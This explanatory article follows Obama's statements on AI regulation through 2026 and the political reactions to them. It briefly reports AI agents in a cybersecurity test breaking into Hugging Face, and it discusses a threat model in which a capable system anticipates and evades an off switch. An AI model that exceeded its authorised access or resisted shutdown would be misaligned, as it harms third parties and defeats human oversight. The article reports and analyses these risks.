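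He said much more on 16 September, in a conversation with the journalist Steve Scully in Erie, Pennsylvania. According to the Singju Post's transcript, he discussed what would be possible if general AI arrived "over the next five to 10 years", including a cure for cancer and nuclear fusion. That would be between 2030 and 2035, whereas in 2016 he had talked about three to five decades. The new dates were only a supposition, and his definition of general AI was loose enough to include a chess program, since he said only that it could do some things that humans can't. Even so, he now thought it worth discussing as something most of his audience would live to see.

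Obama then raised the "science fiction risk" that people would lose control of AI and end up "bowing to our robot masters". He did not think this likely, but he said there was "a non-zero chance" of it and wanted developers to make sure they knew how to turn the system off. This was a change from 2016, when he told his security team not to worry as much yet about machines taking over. An off switch is only a partial answer, because a system capable enough to take over might foresee that someone would try to use it, and businesses that had come to depend on the system might be reluctant to have it shut down.

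Obama thought it more likely that people would use AI as a weapon. As in 2023, his examples were a new strain of smallpox and an attack on critical infrastructure, this time air traffic control. He considered economic disruption certain and more convincing fakes almost certain. He was speaking in a region that had lost much of its manufacturing, and he told the audience that AI could do similar damage to white-collar work. He pointed out that new graduates were finding it harder to get jobs although the economy looked healthy on the surface. He also cited radiology, a highly skilled job that consists largely of recognising patterns in images.

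Obama ranked these dangers by probability. That is a reasonable way to decide what to prepare for first, but it can give too little priority to a small chance of an enormous loss. He did not say how likely he thought a takeover was or how much effort the risk deserved.

Much of his information still came from the industry. He repeated the comparison with electricity that he had taken from an industry insider in 2023, but added that electricity had spread over several generations and AI would spread in a few years. He complained that "essentially five companies", plus a handful in China, would determine everyone's fate without any public conversation about guardrails. He thought the United States could have guardrails and still win the competition to build the most powerful models.

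### The talks with Obama Foundation leaders

Obama developed this argument in two online talks with members of the Obama Foundation's training programme for young leaders. The foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* says the talks were a week apart but gives no dates. One participant, Jenny Romano, belonged to the 2025–2026 European group, and the foundation's *Leaders Program* says the course lasts eight months. The foundation's *Europe* page also lists the article above its review of 2025. The talks therefore probably took place in the first half of 2026, or possibly late in 2025. Obama seems to have said little else about AI in public in early 2026.

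Oyungoo Enkhbold, who runs a free AI course for people in Mongolia and Central Asia, asked how democratic leaders could use AI without turning it against their own citizens. Obama told her that AI would be "a very disruptive technology", even more so than social media. He said governments had usually helped pay for technological revolutions in their early stages, as they had with the internet, whereas private companies controlled AI. He therefore wanted "some public regulatory structure", beginning in the United States, to prevent harms such as deepfakes and to steer the technology towards things people need. He said AI could, for example, speed up cancer research, make energy grids smarter and tutor children in remote villages.

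This goes further than the disclosure and independent testing Obama had asked for in 2023, because he wanted public rules to influence what companies build as well as how safely they build it. He did not say who would run the structure, or whether a company would need permission to release a model. Enkhbold said afterwards that he had pointed to an urgent gap in international guidance on AI. Her wording, rather than his own, is the closest any of these statements comes to the global governance Sacks had accused him of promoting.

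In the second talk, Obama told Romano's group that he had not yet seen an effective regulatory framework. He advised people working on AI to organise across borders around a short list of issues, and named job displacement, safeguards for AI agents and watermarking. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself, such as running code or sending emails, instead of only answering questions. Watermarking hides a signal in AI-generated text, images or sound that software can detect. It works only if the developer adds the signal and nobody removes it, so an image without a watermark may still be AI-generated.

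Of these items, the safeguards for agents come closest to the problem of control, since an agent can do damage before anyone checks its work. The foundation's account does not specify which safeguards Obama had in mind or mention extinction or a loss of human control. Neither came up at Hamilton College, in the post on X or in Hartford. In Erie he had discussed an AI takeover only briefly before moving on to weapons and jobs.

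Obama told the leaders that the most important task for now was to educate the public. People already suspected that AI would take their jobs, make social media worse and change how their children learn, he said, "but nobody's structuring the conversation in a trustworthy way". He expected the economy to change more over the next five to ten years than most people understood, and wanted them to know what to ask of those in power. He also warned the leaders that they would lose support if they sounded condescending.

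## The September 2026 warning and the responses to it

Obama's sharpest warning about AI came in September 2026, in a week of alarming news about it. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026), Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow capabilities work so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly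 agreed.

### The fundraiser

On Thursday 10 September, two days before Amodei's call, Obama appeared at a private Democratic fundraiser in Manhattan with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who asked him how Democrats in Congress should approach AI. Obama answered that AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and that "if we don't get on top of it, I think can be dangerous". Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) reported these remarks, citing the New York Times.

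The event was private, but Obama's office released part of a transcript, which the Associated Press used as the source for *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). His aides therefore chose which parts the public would read, and presumably he wanted people outside the room to hear them.

The remark is milder than some of the coverage suggested. Reuters wrote of "caution", while Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) called it a "stark warning". Obama was describing what might happen if nobody took charge of AI. According to Сизов (2026), in *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту* on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, he went on to say that AI would be useful if people did take charge of it, and that he expected it to speed up drug development.

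Obama's advice was mostly about 2027 and 2028. If Democrats won the House in November and Jeffries became speaker, he wanted them to "put together a framework for a very public conversation". He wanted 2028 presidential candidates to make AI a central issue and to have "a very clear plan" for its safety and economic effects. He also suggested wording for politicians, starting with "Here's our plan for safety" and moving on to a plan for protecting children. The Associated Press took this as advice to make AI a campaign issue. Obama may have meant the campaign then under way, but the reports tie his advice only to later dates.

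He had most to say about jobs. According to the Associated Press, he told Democrats to think about the economic effects "in very concrete ways", including where any job displacement would hit and how they would respond. Raw Story reported that he also asked what to do if many more people could not find full-time work because AI had made them redundant. He was a little more tentative than in Erie a year earlier, where he treated economic disruption as certain. At the fundraiser he talked about what to do "if there's going to be job displacement", though the "if" is only one word in a conversation and may not mean much.

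According to Raw Story, Obama also said he was not a "doomer". In the passages news outlets reported, he did not mention extinction, which was the point of Coxon's warning. But a person can reject the label and still believe that people might lose control of AI. In Erie, Obama had considered this possible but unlikely, and nothing he said at the fundraiser contradicts that.

Obama was also in touch with the people he wanted to regulate. Сизов, relaying the New York Times, writes that he had offered to be a sounding board for the heads of AI companies and had talked to both Amodei and Altman. As in 2023, some of his information came from executives with a commercial interest in AI. Raw Story quotes the New York Times as saying that AI companies and their allies had "flooded" that year's elections with money, so Democrats who took his advice would be promising to regulate an industry that was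 funding campaigns.

### The call for federal regulation

On Monday 14 September, the day after the fundraiser remarks became public, Obama issued a statement calling for federal regulation of AI. The radio and blog reports of this call on 15 September are based on that statement, not the fundraiser remarks.

According to Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation*, Obama warned that AI could lead to a "potential catastrophe" without appropriate safeguards. He asked Washington to act early on safety, the effects on jobs and children, and spreading the benefits widely. "Voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough," he said. He accepted that "we can't stuff AI back in a box", but thought people could decide together how to develop and use it. 720 The Voice's *Obama Calls For Federal AI Regulation* (2026)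 adds that he was encouraged that AI companies were asking for a slowdown, but did not think technology leaders alone should decide AI's future. He also wanted the United States to lead in setting global safety standards.

He now wanted laws, a stronger position than the one he had taken at the fundraiser four days earlier, when he asked for a public conversation and for plans. "Catastrophe" is also a stronger word than "dangerous", though he did not specify what kind he meant. He could have meant an AI system that nobody can stop, or just as easily an engineered virus or an attack on infrastructure, which he had been warning about for years.

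Free Press Journal reported that people saw the line about voluntary standards as criticism of President Trump, whose administration had set up a system for developers to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for security assessments. But Obama's reference to standards "made by a handful of tech companies" better fits what Amodei had proposed two days before. According to Сизов, Amodei wanted companies to let independent safety evaluators examine their models and to agree on common safety standards. Altman promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's.

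There is a good case for Obama's view that this would not be enough. A voluntary standard binds only the companies that accept it, and only for as long as they choose. A company that slows down also risks losing customers and staff to competitors that do not, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A law can apply to all of them at once, at least within one country. Obama had once put more trust in voluntary measures, such as the 2023 agreement on testing, though he called that year's steps only a start.

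### Trump and the race with China

On 13 September, before Obama's statement, a reporter at Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". According to the Associated Press, he also thought that winning would help deal with the risks. He allowed that "we can put guardrails" but did not specify any, and he blamed the alarm on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". In the Associated Press report, he was responding to Amodei and the other executives and did not mention Obama. 720 The Voice reports that he also suggested that the only control AI needs is a "strong and smart" president.

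The argument about China is serious. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States could lose its lead and gain little safety, because somebody else would build the dangerous systems anyway. But this is a much weaker argument against rules that require tests or secure storage of a model, which may take a company little time, than against slowing down unilaterally. Obama had already argued in Erie that the country could have guardrails and still win.

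Trump's argument also assumes that the winner will control what it has built. That may be true of a weapon, which does nothing until somebody uses it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and the American lead did not prevent the attack. If the main danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, building them first does not protect a country and may leave it less time to make them safe.

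Obama's proposal for global standards is a partial answer. If Chinese companies had to follow the same rules as American ones, neither country would lose ground by obeying them. But this would work only if China agreed and each side could check the other's compliance, and the reports of his statement contain no plan for achieving either. Chinese President Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States later that month, and the Associated Press expected him to discuss AI with the US president.

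### What Democrats did

In a statement that Сизов reports, Jeffries said Obama was right that AI required decisive action, and accused Republicans of giving up their responsibility to govern. He had gone further than Obama in one respect on ABC's *This Week* on 13 September, when he called for action "so that we can slow down" and cited the executives who had just said the same. In the reported parts of his remarks, Obama welcomed the companies' call for a slowdown but did not ask the government to impose one.

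Jeffries told ABC that House Democrats would meet on Tuesday 15 September and treat AI as a high priority. The next day, 107 of them, about half the party's House members, wrote to the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked him to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson signalled that the recess would go ahead. Four Democratic members of the House's AI caucus also held a press conference that day, and each said that voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough.

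This closely resembles what Obama had said two days earlier, but he probably deserves little credit for it. House Democrats had already asked Johnson in August to call the heads of AI companies to testify, and the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call would have given them enough reason to act. Jeffries described the attack when he and two other party leaders pressed their case on 17 September. At most, Obama's support made it easier for cautious members to join in. According to a New York Times passage quoted by Raw Story, his comments carried "considerable weight" in a party with no clear leader.

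Two House Democrats presented AI safety as a bipartisan concern, although Obama had advised Democrats to present it as *their* plan. Katherine Clark, their second-ranking leader in the House, said on 17 September, "This is not a Republican or Democratic issue." Don Beyer, one of the four at the press conference, said that many members of both parties wanted serious action before the recess. Campaigning on an issue can commit a party to acting on it, but it can also persuade the other party to oppose the idea, and Democrats needed Republican votes to pass anything in that Congress. The argument became more partisan during the month. *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety* (Prior, 2026) reports that by 30 September Jeffries was calling Trump's rejection of federal guardrails the "height of irresponsibility".

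### Too narrow, too controlling or too vague

Greg Sargent, a columnist at the left-leaning *New Republic*, thought Democrats were not ambitious enough. He wrote in *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI* (Sargent, 2026) that most of them had "more or less the right position" but that their arguments were "way too narrow" to convey what was at stake. Obama's own advice is partly open to this criticism. At the fundraiser he raised specific questions about jobs, but on safety he said only that Democrats should have a plan. That choice makes political sense because voters can picture losing a job more easily than losing control of a machine. But a party that talks mainly about jobs may end up with laws focused on them, and retraining or unemployment insurance would not stop an AI agent from breaking into other people's computers.

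Some conservatives saw a bid for power. In *Hmmm*, a post on the conservative site Hot Air, Welborn (2026) commented that AI was "precisely the sort of things Democrats would want to establish control over". The remark is about motives and gives no reason to think that regulation would be harmful. David Sacks had made a fuller version of the charge in 2025, accusing Obama of helping a campaign for global AI governance. The September statement gives that charge a little more support, because Obama now openly wanted worldwide safety standards. But he wanted Washington to lead in setting them, which is far short of handing control to an international body.

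The worry about government control is stronger when considered apart from Obama's motives. Officials who can decide which models a company may release could use that power to favour friends or suppress opinions. However, the federal government was already using such power without a new law. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. A law could extend this kind of power, but it could also limit it, for example by setting out the grounds on which officials may block a model and letting the company appeal to a court.

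The lack of detail is a harder problem for Obama. In *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI*, published on the site American Almanac, Benson (2026) complained that Jeffries had said on ABC that urgent action was needed, without naming a bill or any specific regulation. The same is true of what Obama reportedly said that month. He listed subjects that a law should cover, but did not say which models it should apply to, who would test them, or what would happen to a model that failed.

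Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, replied on behalf of her party, "We have legislative proposals ready." One of them was her own FRONTIER Act. She thought the willpower to move them forward was missing. Her reply addresses the claim that Democrats had no bills, but it does not settle which bill Obama supports. In his defence, a former president has no vote in Congress, and he had been more specific before. In 2023 he asked for independent checks on companies' safety tests, and later, in his talks with Obama Foundation leaders, he asked for safeguards on AI agents. Even so, almost any politician can agree that AI needs safety laws. The disagreements begin when a law places a burden on somebody, and in September he did not say which burdens he would accept.

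### The election and after

Obama campaigned for Democrats in October, and AI does not seem to have been one of his main themes. On 24 October he spoke for two Senate candidates, former senator Sherrod Brown in Cleveland, Ohio, and Abdul El-Sayed in Detroit, Michigan. Agence France-Presse's *Obama blasts Trump while campaigning for Democrats* (2026) reports that he blamed the Trump administration for the rising cost of living and for an unnecessary war with Iran. The article does not mention AI, but a short news report leaves out most of a speech, so he may have brought it up in passing.

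If he did leave it out, he was not necessarily ignoring his own advice, which mostly concerned the next Congress and the next presidential race. The cost of living was also a top concern for voters, and AI was part of that debate. The Associated Press reported in September that people in both parties were objecting to data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies use, because of rising electricity bills and the loss of farmland and water. Obama's reported remarks that month covered safety, children and jobs, but not data centres.

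Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and expects hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many votes.

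Any bill will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto, so a House majority cannot by itself pass the laws that Obama called for four days after the fundraiser. The public conversation he asked for at the fundraiser does not require legislation, and a House majority can call the heads of AI companies to testify in public, as Democrats had wanted Johnson to do in August.
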